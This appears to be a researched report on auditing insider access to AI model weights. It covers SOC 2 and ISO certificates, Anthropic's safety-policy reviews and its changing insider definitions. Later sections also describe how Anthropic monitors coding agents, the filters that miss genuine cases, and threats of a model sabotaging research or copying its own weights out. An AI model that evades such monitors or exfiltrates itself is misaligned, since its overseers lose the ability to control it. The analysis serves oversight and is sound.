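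Finally, an insider may conceal evidence from the auditor. The PCAOB gives the example of employees who hide a theft by forging signatures or falsifying electronic approvals. It adds that audits rarely involve authenticating such records, and that auditors are not trained as experts in authentication. Administrators are especially well placed to conceal evidence because some can change the logs the auditor will inspect. Companies can reduce this danger by sending logs to a separate system that those administrators can't alter, and auditors can reduce it by arriving unannounced.

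An audit can partly close several of these gaps if the company pays for a wider scope, more frequent tests and independent copies of the logs.

### Error and fraud

Financial auditors use established terms to distinguish careless insiders from dishonest ones. An error is unintentional. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for auditors in many countries, defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, lists an insider selling technological data to a competitor as an example of fraud.

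The same audit exception can result from a mistake or a deliberate act. A contractor's account might stay open for nine days because a manager forgot to report the departure, or because a friend in the technology department left it open on purpose. Either case counts as one late closure in the sample. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors to consider the cause of each exception as well as the number of exceptions, and says that an intentional one ordinarily calls for a broader look at what else may be wrong.

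Both boards warn that a procedure that detects errors well may not detect fraud. A dishonest employee who knows which records the auditor inspects can make sure those are in order, whereas a forgetful manager isn't trying to hide anything. The IAASB says the auditor's chance of finding a fraud depends on the perpetrator's skill, the degree of collusion and the seniority of those involved. It considers fraud by managers harder to detect than fraud by other employees, because managers can often override the controls.

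According to the PCAOB, three conditions are generally present when fraud occurs: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way for the person to justify the act. Access controls mainly affect opportunity. An auditor who tests them learns little about whether an engineer has debts or a grievance, or believes the public deserves to see the model. The IAASB accepts that an auditor may be unable to observe the attitudes that let people justify fraud.

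A financial audit also has a second source of evidence that an access audit often lacks. After testing the controls, the auditor tests the accounts themselves, for instance by counting cash or asking customers to confirm what they owe. In one example from the PCAOB's sampling standard, a serious misstatement has a 50% chance of getting past the controls, then a 30% chance of getting past the auditor's comparisons of figures, and then a 33% chance of getting past detailed tests. Multiplying these gives about a 5% chance that it gets past all three, compared with 50% for the controls alone.

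An access auditor can't easily add those later stages. Stolen cash leaves a shortfall that an auditor can count, but copying a weight file leaves the original in place. The closest substitute is to search the logs for unexplained copies, which works only if the logs cover every route by which a file could leave. A financial audit may not help either. The PCAOB's fraud standard covers theft only where it makes the financial statements materially wrong, and a company's accounts could remain accurate after an employee copied its best model.

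### The expectations gap

Investors have often assumed that a clean financial audit means nobody committed fraud. The expectations gap is the difference between what users expect from an audit and what an audit is. The IAASB's *Fraud and Going Concern in an Audit of Financial Statements*, a discussion paper open for comment until January 2021, followed a series of corporate scandals, including the collapse of the German payments company Wirecard. Wirecard admitted that about $2.6 billion of its recorded assets probably did not exist.

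The paper divides the gap into three parts, following the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants. The *knowledge gap* is the difference between what the public thinks auditors do and what they do. An example is a customer who reads a SOC 2 report as proof that no employee can steal data. The *performance gap* arises when auditors fail to do what a standard requires because its wording is unclear or ambiguous. The Cloud Security Alliance's inconsistent wording on how quickly to remove access could cause such a gap. The *evolution gap* covers areas where audits need to change to meet public demand or account for new technology. An example is general security criteria that don't mention model weights.

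Clearer reports can narrow the first of these and clearer standards can narrow the second, but the third requires new tests. The paper also describes a "reasonableness gap", where the public expects more than any auditor could deliver. For example, an auditor could not certify under any criteria that every authorised researcher will remain honest. A "hindsight gap" appears after a disaster, when people overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Critics of an audit that preceded a theft should allow for this and ask whether the theft exploited a weakness within the auditor's scope.

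Some people who responded to the IAASB wanted auditors to do more to find fraud, while others replied that nobody could design an audit of accounts to find all of it. In July 2025 the IAASB (2025) announced that it had revised its fraud standard in response to public concern, with clearer responsibilities for auditors and more openness in their reports. The PIOB, the public-interest body that oversees the IAASB's standards, stressed that the inherent limits of an audit do not diminish the auditor's responsibility. Under the revised standard, auditors also may not use those limits to excuse weak evidence.

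The revised standard governs audits of financial statements, so it doesn't change what a SOC 2 auditor must do. But its approach would suit access audits. An auditor could state in the report which dishonest acts the tests might have detected and which they could not. For a similar reason, Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to specify the level of assurance each audit provides. They expect audits at the lower two of their four levels to detect some errors but to be less likely to detect deliberate deception.

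### The case for audits

An audit can also change the risk itself, but the calculation so far has treated audits only as a source of information. With the same invented figures, if preparing for an audit leads every company to fix half of the control failures that would have led to a theft, the risk at each falls from 5% to 4%. If all of them then pass, the results don't help a customer choose between them, but every company is safer than it would have been without the audit.

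Much of that improvement comes from removing easy opportunities. A company that expects an auditor to compare its active accounts with a list of people who have left has a reason to do so first. It may find the researcher's key that stayed active for 49 days, or a group of engineers who still have administrator rights from an old project. These failures are common enough for sampling to find, and they matter because an insider who wouldn't defeat a strong control may still use an account that was left open. Brundage and colleagues argue that the prospect of outside review can lead developers to invest in protections earlier. They add that auditors who work for several companies can pass on good methods and notice weaknesses that the companies share.

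To pass, a company also has to produce records, because an auditor can't test approvals that nobody wrote down or reads of a weight file that no system logged. If a model later appears on a competitor's servers, investigators can use the same records to try to work out who copied it and when. Without them, everyone who had access may remain a suspect.

Records can also deter theft. The IAASB distinguishes prevention, which reduces the opportunities for fraud, from deterrence, which persuades people not to commit it because they expect detection and punishment. Deterrence can affect even people whose access is proper. An approved researcher who knows that the system logs every copy under their name, and that somebody checks the logs, has more reason not to steal one.

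Audits also make false statements riskier for companies. A company can write on its website that it takes security seriously without committing itself to anything an outsider could check. For a SOC 2 examination, however, its managers sign an assertion specific enough for an auditor to contradict in a report to customers. Auditors face risks too. A specialist quoted in the Journal of Accountancy said that state accountancy boards should hear about firms that don't follow the standards. Another noted that an accountant can be liable for a third party's false claims if the firm has endorsed them through action or inaction.

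Brundage and colleagues argue that without credible audits, a careless developer can make the same security claims as a careful one while spending less on security, so buyers can't reward the careful developer. Audits help only if the careless developer would have to improve to pass them. They also take money and staff time, which puts careful companies at a disadvantage if only they agree to be audited, so Brundage and colleagues want most leading developers to take part.

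Deterrence is the broadest of these benefits, but it depends on the insider expecting to face consequences. It works less well on someone who plans to move outside the courts' jurisdiction, a leaker willing to accept punishment for a cause, or an employee who fears a foreign government more than a prosecutor.

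## The certificates AI developers hold

When customers ask about security, AI developers usually point them to a web page of certificates and audit reports. Most of the reports are confidential, so anyone without access to them has to infer what the auditors examined from a few lines about scope.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish

According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest SOC 2 Type 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, starting right after the period of an earlier report on the first half of 2025. Someone who relies on the latest report in December 2026 has no audited evidence about the previous five months. The auditor applied all five of the AICPA's categories of criteria except processing integrity.

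OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (28 July 2026) shows which of eight business products are in scope for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a related privacy standard. Six are in scope for all three, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding assistant Codex and the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. ChatGPT Business and Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, are each in scope for two. The list includes no consumer version of ChatGPT. Two separate products for government customers are in scope for FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, at its Low and Moderate levels.

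OpenAI's pages differ on which products its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers. *Security & privacy* lists the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The July list also includes Codex and the versions of ChatGPT for healthcare and for teachers. OpenAI may have widened the certificate without updating the other page, or it may count the newer products as part of the first three services. The certificate is public, so readers interested in a particular product can check its wording.

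Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001, and ISO/IEC 42001 (a newer standard for managing AI) for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API. The list gives no audit periods, and readers have to request the documents. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), valid from 9 April 2026 to 8 April 2029, is more specific about scope. It describes both Claude for Enterprise and the API as running in a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". A production environment is the set of systems that serve customers, separate from those where staff develop and test new work.

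Google sells access to its models through Google Cloud, which has regular SOC audits of its products, systems and infrastructure. According to the think tank CEPA, Google Cloud also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, as do Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

Some badges on trust pages represent self-assessments rather than audits. OpenAI writes that the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry has "evaluated" its API and business products. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) classes the entry as Level 1, a self-assessment in which the company fills in a questionnaire about its own controls. OpenAI's badge includes the words "Self-Assessment", but a hurried reader could easily take the sentence above it to mean that an outsider had checked the answers.

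### Whether the scope includes weights and research systems

The audit firm Schellman has found that organisations generally limit the scope of their ISO certificates to customer-facing systems, because it is usually customers who ask for the certificate. Organisations can include other systems if they choose.

The public scope statements of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud follow this pattern. The table does not cover xAI, Meta, Mistral or the Chinese developers, which may also hold certificates.

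| Company | What the public wording covers | Research clusters and training code | Stored model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Named business and government products and the infrastructure that supports them; "products and models" under ISO/IEC 42001 only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; copies that serve customers may be in scope |
| Anthropic | Commercial products and the production environment | Not mentioned; "production" suggests that they are outside | Not mentioned; copies that serve customers may be in scope |
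| Google Cloud | Cloud products, systems and infrastructure | Unclear; the wording could include machines used for training | Unclear |

An audit may not have covered every copy of a model's weights. A server has to load a model to answer a customer's question, so a copy of every released model must be in or near the systems the auditor examined, and the auditor may have tested who can read that copy. But the same weights may also be on a research cluster, where more people may need them, and an unreleased model may exist only there.

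OpenAI's choice of the confidentiality category could help. It covers information that a company has designated as confidential, and the AICPA gives trade secrets and intellectual property as examples. The auditor would have had to consider how OpenAI protects its weights if the company designated them as confidential within the audited system, but could have given them little attention if it designated only customers' data. The full report should show what OpenAI designated, but only customers with an account can open it.

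Companies also make claims about access to models that no public audit result supports. In a summary of its commitments updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic says it protects its models with two-party controls, validation of each user's access and multifactor login. It also says that independent assessors evaluate its security and that the resulting documents are on its trust site. Anthropic does not say in the summary whether the assessors tested the two-party controls, and both statements could be true even if they did not.

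### Controls that belong to the cloud company

Developers that rent computing power depend on another company's staff and buildings. An older version of Anthropic's supplier list, archived by ConductAtlas, includes Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft Azure as infrastructure for all Anthropic products.

An accountant can deal with such a supplier in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the supplier describes its own controls and the accountant tests them along with the customer's. This requires the supplier's cooperation, which a large cloud company has little reason to give each of its customers. Under the more common carve-out method, the accountant leaves out the supplier's controls and states which ones must be working for the opinion to hold.

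METR's report, which carves out AWS, lists only two assumptions about AWS: that it physically secures the data centres and that it destroys old equipment. The list does not cover AWS engineers who might reach a customer's data through the software that runs the machines. The report does not describe AWS's actual controls.

The missing evidence is in the cloud company's own reports. AWS's *SOC FAQs* describes a SOC 2 report on security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, and a public SOC 3 version. A careful customer would read both the developer's report and the cloud company's, checking that their periods overlap and that the cloud report covers the services the developer uses. If the developer has three cloud suppliers, the customer would have four reports to read. The developer's auditor may never test the access of a cloud engineer who can reach the machines holding a model's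 weights.

### What a public SOC 3 report leaves out

A SOC 2 report is a restricted-use document. METR's is addressed to customers, business partners and regulators who know enough about its service and controls to interpret the findings. METR published it anyway, but this revealed less than it would for most companies because METR's is a Type 1 report, which contains no test results.

A company can give a SOC 3 report to anyone. The report has the same scope as the related SOC 2 report, as Google Cloud's *SOC 3* explains, but much less detail. It includes the auditor's opinion, the managers' assertion, and a short account of the system's boundaries and the company's commitments to customers. It omits the list of controls, the auditor's tests, and the test results.

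In the earlier leaver example, customers could read about both late closures in the SOC 2 report. If the auditor decided the delays were not serious enough to qualify the opinion, the SOC 3 report would not mention them. It would not disclose the three-day limit either, so the public could not judge whether that limit was strict enough.

The tracking site StackPosture (2026) listed a SOC 3 report among OpenAI's credentials in June 2026. For someone interested in model weights, the most useful part of such a report is the description of the system's boundaries, because it can be more exact than a sentence on a trust page.

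### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the approach of ISO/IEC 27001 to managing the risks of AI systems. It also requires the company to assess how those systems may affect people. Its Annex A lists 38 controls on matters such as the quality of training data, testing before release, information for users and dealings with suppliers.

OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 system has the broadest scope of any the company describes. It covers consumer and business "products and models" in OpenAI's roles as an AI producer, which designs and develops AI systems, and as an AI provider, which offers them to others. None of OpenAI's other scope statements mention models, and a reader might take this one to mean that an auditor checked who can copy them.

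Of these certificates, ISO/IEC 42001 has the widest scope but reveals the least about access, because the standard has no detailed counterpart to the ISO/IEC 27001 controls on access rights and privileged accounts. Its controls do include documenting the computing resources an AI system uses and keeping logs while the system runs. A company might identify theft of its model weights as an AI risk and treat it with security controls, and the auditor could then check how it had applied them. Another company could handle the risk under its information security programme and show the ISO/IEC 42001 auditor little about staff access.

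One of its controls does bear on insider risk, because it requires the company to give people a way to report concerns about its AI systems. Someone who trusts that process may be less likely to take a safety concern to the press, though it would not deter an employee who wants to sell the weights.

CEPA similarly points out that a certificate confirms that a company has a process for managing AI risks, but does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude. Certifiers are themselves assessed, however. Schellman issued Anthropic's certificate under accreditation from a US body, the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets competence and consistency requirements for organisations that audit AI management systems. ISO (2025) published it two years after the first standard.

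### SOC 2 criteria and AI in 2026

SOC 2 still had no AI category in November 2026, so accountants applied the same access criteria to AI developers as to payroll services.

The company has to supply the AI-specific detail. In its system description, for example, METR explains that staff roles determine which tiers of AI model a person can use. A developer could likewise describe who may read weights, how a second person approves a copy and how quickly a temporary permission expires. The auditor would then have to assess those controls. But a developer that describes only a login system and a quarterly review can still satisfy the criteria.

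Companies can also ask the accountant to test criteria from another framework in the same engagement, which is called a SOC 2+. The Cloud Security Alliance's controls for model providers would be a natural addition. Adding them would cost the developer more and might produce awkward findings, and customers who only ask for "a SOC 2" give the developer no reason to add them.

### The quality of SOC 2 audits

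The value of a report depends largely on the accounting firm that signs it, and some firms compete mainly on speed. The Journal of Accountancy describes dozens of software vendors that promise SOC 2 "compliance", a word that isn't used in the examinations, in weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign an opinion, so some have built networks of firms that can, often small and sometimes with overseas operations. Their marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year.

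The software can improve an audit by collecting settings and account lists directly from a company's systems, which is better evidence than screenshots the company chooses. METR uses one such product, Vanta. But the vendor may begin to control the audit. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about contracts that limit their power to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

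Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some suppliers would be identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with the cheap suppliers and has a commercial interest in saying so, but the AICPA treats the problem as real. A template would be especially poor at finding insider risks at an AI developer, because it might omit contractors and the keys to weight storage.

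The profession's main safeguard is peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm inspect a selection of its work. In guidance issued in May 2026, the AICPA told reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, the Journal of Accountancy reported. If reviewers see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may compare about five engagements led by different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably class the work as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its quality procedures or have outsiders check completed work. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also treats the number of hours spent on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor.

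Anyone can look up an audit firm's peer review status and the date of its last review in an AICPA database, according to Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026). Plante Moran also suggests asking whether the auditor has a relationship with a tool provider. But a reader needs the auditor's name first, and OpenAI's portal refers only to "an independent third-party auditor". Even a good peer review is evidence only about the firm's work in general, since the reviewer may not have examined its audit of the AI developer.

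The allegations against Delve, the compliance start-up accused of supplying fabricated evidence, describe this market at its worst. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, two former MIT students founded the company, which reached a valuation of $300 million. In *Delve*, an anonymous former client writing as DeepDelver (2026) also accused it of writing the auditors' conclusions for audit firms that then approved them without doing proper work. If that is true, the independent examination that the auditors' opinion depends on did not take place.

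Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several clients, including the AI software companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to competitors. By early April, the start-up investor Y Combinator had parted ways with Delve. Delve removed audit firms it considered substandard from its network, offered customers free new audits and penetration tests, and stressed that its templates were only starting points, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by the Mexican university UDLAP. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. This response supports the claim that some of the audits were poor but does not establish that Delve fabricated anything. The central accusation still rests largely on an anonymous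 account and leaked documents.

### Conclusions from a certificate alone

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from an accredited certifier that names a developer's API and business chatbot is enough, on its own, for an outsider to reasonably conclude that the company has a working system for managing security risks to those services. The outsider can also conclude that someone independent has examined the system and will return each year. This evidence is relevant to a customer deciding whether to upload contracts.

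The same certificate should change the estimated risk of weight theft much less. In the earlier invented example, a clean audit of every relevant system cut the estimated annual risk from 5% to about 4%. If only half of the control failures that could lead to a theft would occur in the certified services, and the rest in research systems outside the audit's scope, the estimate falls only to about 4.5%. An outsider who doesn't know which systems the audit covered can't tell which figure to use.

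The developer could remove much of this uncertainty without publishing anything useful to a thief. It could name the audit firm and state whether the audited system includes the storage of unreleased weights, whether the tests that leavers lose their access include contractors, and whether the auditor found exceptions in either area.

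## Reviews under company safety policies and AI laws

SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 apply to almost any company that holds other people's data, so their criteria do not mention model theft. The leading AI developers address it in their safety policies, and Anthropic has promised to let outsiders check whether it follows its own. California, New York and the European Union have also adopted rules under which developers describe how they protect model weights from their own staff.

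Among company safety policies, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the fullest public record. It is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Under the policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months describing the dangers its models pose, its safeguards against them, and its own estimate of the remaining risk.

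### The procedural compliance review

Anthropic promises to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check that the latest Risk Report appeared on time, that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of carrying out the policy) approved it, and that at least 200 employees received an unredacted copy. Staff must also have a way to report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board must get quarterly updates on those reports. The reviewer can check all of this from records without judging whether anyone could steal the weights.

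One commitment relates more closely to access controls. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy departures from it, usually in the next report. If the company described two-party authorisation for model weights, suspended it for four months and then disclosed the suspension, a reviewer could mark the commitment as met. Anthropic also says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but this does not cover temporary changes. A rule like this is reasonable because a company that failed its review whenever it admitted a lapse would have a motive to hide lapses. But a pass is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard was working.

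No such review appears in the public record. Anthropic first promised one in October 2024, but the entries in its log of changes to the policy, up to 26 May 2026, don't mention any (Anthropic, 2026). One may have taken place privately, since the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result.

The closest example is Anthropic's 2024 review of itself, after the policy's first year. The review found that the company had finished one round of model evaluations three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design the tests in one domain around a required safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way of tracking its compliance. None concerned who could access the model weights. These are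 typical findings for a procedural review, which can establish a three-day delay much more easily than a weakness in security.

### External review of Risk Reports

Different rules govern outside review of the Risk Reports themselves. The reviewer reads an almost unredacted report, then publishes an opinion on its evidence, its reasoning and the company's choice of redactions. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal ties to anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, must approve the choice of reviewer.

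| | Procedural compliance review | External review of a Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did Anthropic take the steps its policy requires? | Does the evidence support Anthropic's estimate of the risk? |
| When required | About once a year | When a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", or when the Trust asks |
| Conditions on the reviewer | A third party; the policy adds nothing more | Expertise, no conflicts of interest, approval by the Trust |
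| Publication | Not promised | The reviewer publishes its findings |

A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A report is "significantly redacted" if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. A review is compulsory only if both conditions hold, and Anthropic's own officers normally decide whether they do. The Trust's power to ask for a review, added in April 2026, is therefore an important check. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, the Trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report. No review was compulsory either, because Anthropic still held in August that its models fell short of the threshold.

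Anthropic has invited reviews that it was not required to undergo. METR, the nonprofit whose SOC 2 report was discussed earlier, started with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and in May METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic gave METR nonpublic material and prepared changes to both documents during the reviews.

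Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's May review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report did not adequately support this. A reviewer checking procedure rather than substance would have had no grounds for objecting, because the report was published on time with the required headings.

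However, these reviews concern what models might do, and cover employees only incidentally. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which METR examined in March, expressly excludes threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role. It includes an appendix on weight security because a model might try to copy itself out of the company. METR's willingness to disagree makes its conclusions about models more credible, but it isn't evidence about theft by staff.

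### The dispute over insiders

Anthropic has changed its definition of an insider over time, and the change matters more to an auditor than any single control. Version 2.0 of its safety policy, from October 2024, set out the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard, which the company would have to meet before releasing sufficiently dangerous models. The standard required the company to be highly protected against most attempts to steal model weights. The attackers in scope included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. The only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

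On the same day, Anthropic published its plans for meeting the standard, many of which addressed staff. The company intended to divide sensitive information into compartments, set up an insider threat programme, remove standing high-level access to model weights and plant fake weights as bait for intruders. It also wanted outside specialists to simulate insider attacks. But it called these descriptions non-binding, so a reviewer could not have treated a missing item as a breach.

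On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 widened the exclusion to cover all "sophisticated" insiders and all those compromised by a state. Eight days later Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4, so the timing of the change invites suspicion, whatever the reasons for it.

Anthropic gave reasons based on the two dangers that called for the ASL-3 standard. The first was that a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger depends on many users getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any question) than through theft. The few employees capable of stealing the weights would therefore not change the risk much. The second danger was a model sabotaging AI research from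 inside the company, which generally doesn't require theft.

The first argument is weaker than the second. One thief who posted the weights online would give many people a model without safeguards, and the company could not patch the copies as it can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic could reply that such a theft is improbable, but that depends on how honest and closely watched a small group of people are, which the revised standard gives nobody a reason to test.

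Later criticism turned to the companies that host Anthropic's models. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, interpreted this as including teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's models run in these companies' data centres, so some of their staff might be able to reach the weights without breaking in from outside. The post argued that Anthropic was failing to meet its standard if it could not withstand an attempt by one of these hosts.

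Anthropic's side replied that this threat was outside the policy's scope, as the May revision had made clear. The critics disagreed, pointing out that the policy still listed corporate espionage teams as in scope. They also noted that the only insiders the standard had to stop were "basic" ones, defined as people without persistent or time-limited access to systems that process weights. On the company's reading, hundreds of people who had never worked for Anthropic would count as "sophisticated insiders" whom the standard did not have to stop, and few readers of the policy would have noticed this.

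Anthropic's reading is possible because the definition depends on access and doesn't mention the person's employer. The critics' reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "corporate espionage teams". The policy had no rule for which passage should prevail when a person fits both descriptions. The word "probably" in the post's title is fair, since an outsider could only reason about what a cloud host's staff might do, without examining the controls that Anthropic and its hosts had agreed on.

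### How the definition decides the result

Four people show how much depends on the wording.

| Person | Under the October 2024 wording | After the May 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter with no access to systems that process weights | In scope | In scope |
| Researcher who can request temporary access | In scope | Out of scope |
| Administrator with standing access, working for a foreign state | Out of scope if "highly sophisticated" | Out of scope |
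| Cloud company's engineer who can reach the machines | Not separately addressed | Disputed |

Suppose a tester plays the part of the researcher, gets approval on a false pretext and copies the weights. Under the 2024 wording, an auditor would have to treat this as evidence that the company did not meet its standard. Under the revised wording, with the company's security unchanged, the auditor could mark the standard as met and record the event as a useful observation about a threat that the standard does not cover.

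Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines "sophisticated" by access alone, which makes the word misleading because it suggests unusual skill. A junior engineer with a routine project can qualify, while a gifted hacker in the finance department does not.

A definition based on access also excludes more people as access widens. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom can request access to weights. The standard requires protection against the other 950. If the company lets 500 people request access, the standard requires protection against only 500, although ten times as many people could now use permitted access to steal the weights. An auditor who checked only the standard might find it easier to pass the company after the change. Counting the excluded people and reporting the number to the board would at least show whether it was growing.

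The February report isn't entirely consistent on this point either. In one appendix, Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders "or insiders who have persistent access", and in the next it defines sophisticated insiders to include people with time-limited access. It may have meant the same thing in both places. An auditor would need to settle this before starting work, because at a company that has abolished standing access, nearly everyone who handles weights has time-limited access.

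A company can still have defences against people the standard excludes. A limit on how fast data can leave the network slows an authorised researcher as much as a stranger, and requiring a second approver may do the same. But the exclusion means the company doesn't have to show that these measures are enough against those people.

### A stricter rule for the whole industry

Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for every developer. The recommendations are much stricter about insiders. Under them, once AI systems can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use its models to do much more catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring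 that apply to employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". It also recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which includes defences against insiders.

This goes well beyond the earlier standard. It covers theft and also misuse inside the company, such as an engineer removing a model's safeguards or using internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product. It also covers people whom ordinary access controls rarely restrain, namely those who write the rules and choose the auditors. An auditor would have to find out whether a chief executive could order an exception and whether anyone could refuse.

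Anthropic has not committed to these recommendations. It says it cannot do so on its own, because the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped work while careless ones carried on. It would follow them in certain circumstances, such as if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead of every competitor. Otherwise, at the same threshold, it plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and models. A procedural reviewer could fault Anthropic for failing to report its progress on the logs, but not for leaving its chief executive unsupervised.

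### Weight security in the 2026 Risk Reports

The February Risk Report lists ten notable controls over weights. Anthropic had already described two of them, limits on outgoing data and approval by a second employee, in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 security measures, which it presented as protection against attackers not backed by a state. The list also includes software that lets employees' devices run only approved programs, rules that stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the company's secured area, and a requirement that people with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. Another control rejects sensitive operations from unapproved networks, even when the person has valid credentials.

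Most of these controls work best against someone who has stolen an employee's password or infected a laptop. An employee with an approved device, a security key and an office desk would easily satisfy the hourly login and the network rule. The storage rule, the limit on outgoing data and the second approval would hinder that person. Anthropic acknowledges that defence against sophisticated insiders needs "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In May 2025, it had instead explained the gap by saying that the dangers in question did not warrant such protection.

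Anthropic adds that it has tried to align the programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, while extending them to cover risks specific to model weights. This is not an audit result, because a company can align a control with a standard without asking the auditor to test it. A general audit is least likely to include the extensions.

By August, Anthropic was running an internal model that thezvi describes as somewhat more capable than its best public one. The company was still protecting weights at the ASL-3 level, which does not cover attacks by states that target it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of that month also lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by its own models, so the same controls now have to work against outsiders, employees and software agents.

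### Monitoring of agents

The February report gives unusually detailed figures on how Anthropic monitors its coding agents. For over 90% of employees, an AI supervisor examined at least 10% of the code changes and commands that agents produced. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Other models filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries along with about 20 full transcripts. In tests with planted misbehaviour, the supervisor caught between 91% and 100% of cases, but most of the cases were artificial, and the tests did not include the models that filtered its alerts.

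Agents usually had to show employees any unfamiliar command before running it, which added a further check. Anthropic considered this check weak because nearly all the commands were harmless, so people stopped reading them carefully, and most users had set their tools to approve simple actions automatically. Two-party authorisation for weights could weaken in the same way if colleagues rarely see a bad request.

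In August, Anthropic was reading about 50 transcripts a week by hand. Its second-stage filter cut false alarms by a factor of roughly 185, according to thezvi, but also discarded most of the genuine cases in two of its tests. A METR employee who tried to defeat the monitoring found several new weaknesses, none as serious as those the company already knew about.

### The failures that Anthropic disclosed

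The most widely reported failure in the August report concerned contractors who rate and compare models' answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on these contractors' platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The failure involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

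Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the cause was a technical marker intended for internal use, which switched off both the filters for this traffic and the logging of their alerts. The contractors given this trusted treatment had not been properly checked. Outside suppliers recruited and vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of these suppliers could not have screened out even an unskilled bad actor.

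Anthropic found the problem itself, some time after its February report. It then had Claude Sonnet 5 review all the exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 of the test transcripts. They found no clearly worrying misuse, only a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful purposes. This result is reassuring if Claude Sonnet 5 rarely missed a dangerous exchange. It doesn't make the control any better, because for eleven months the company relied on none of 50,000 people attempting misuse.

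An ordinary audit would have struggled to catch this failure. An auditor who sampled the filters' alerts and checked that staff had dealt with each one could have found a perfect record, because the missing alerts had never entered the log, just as some leavers were missing from the incomplete list. To catch the failure, the auditor would have had to start from a list of every route by which people reach the models, then send a forbidden test question through each.

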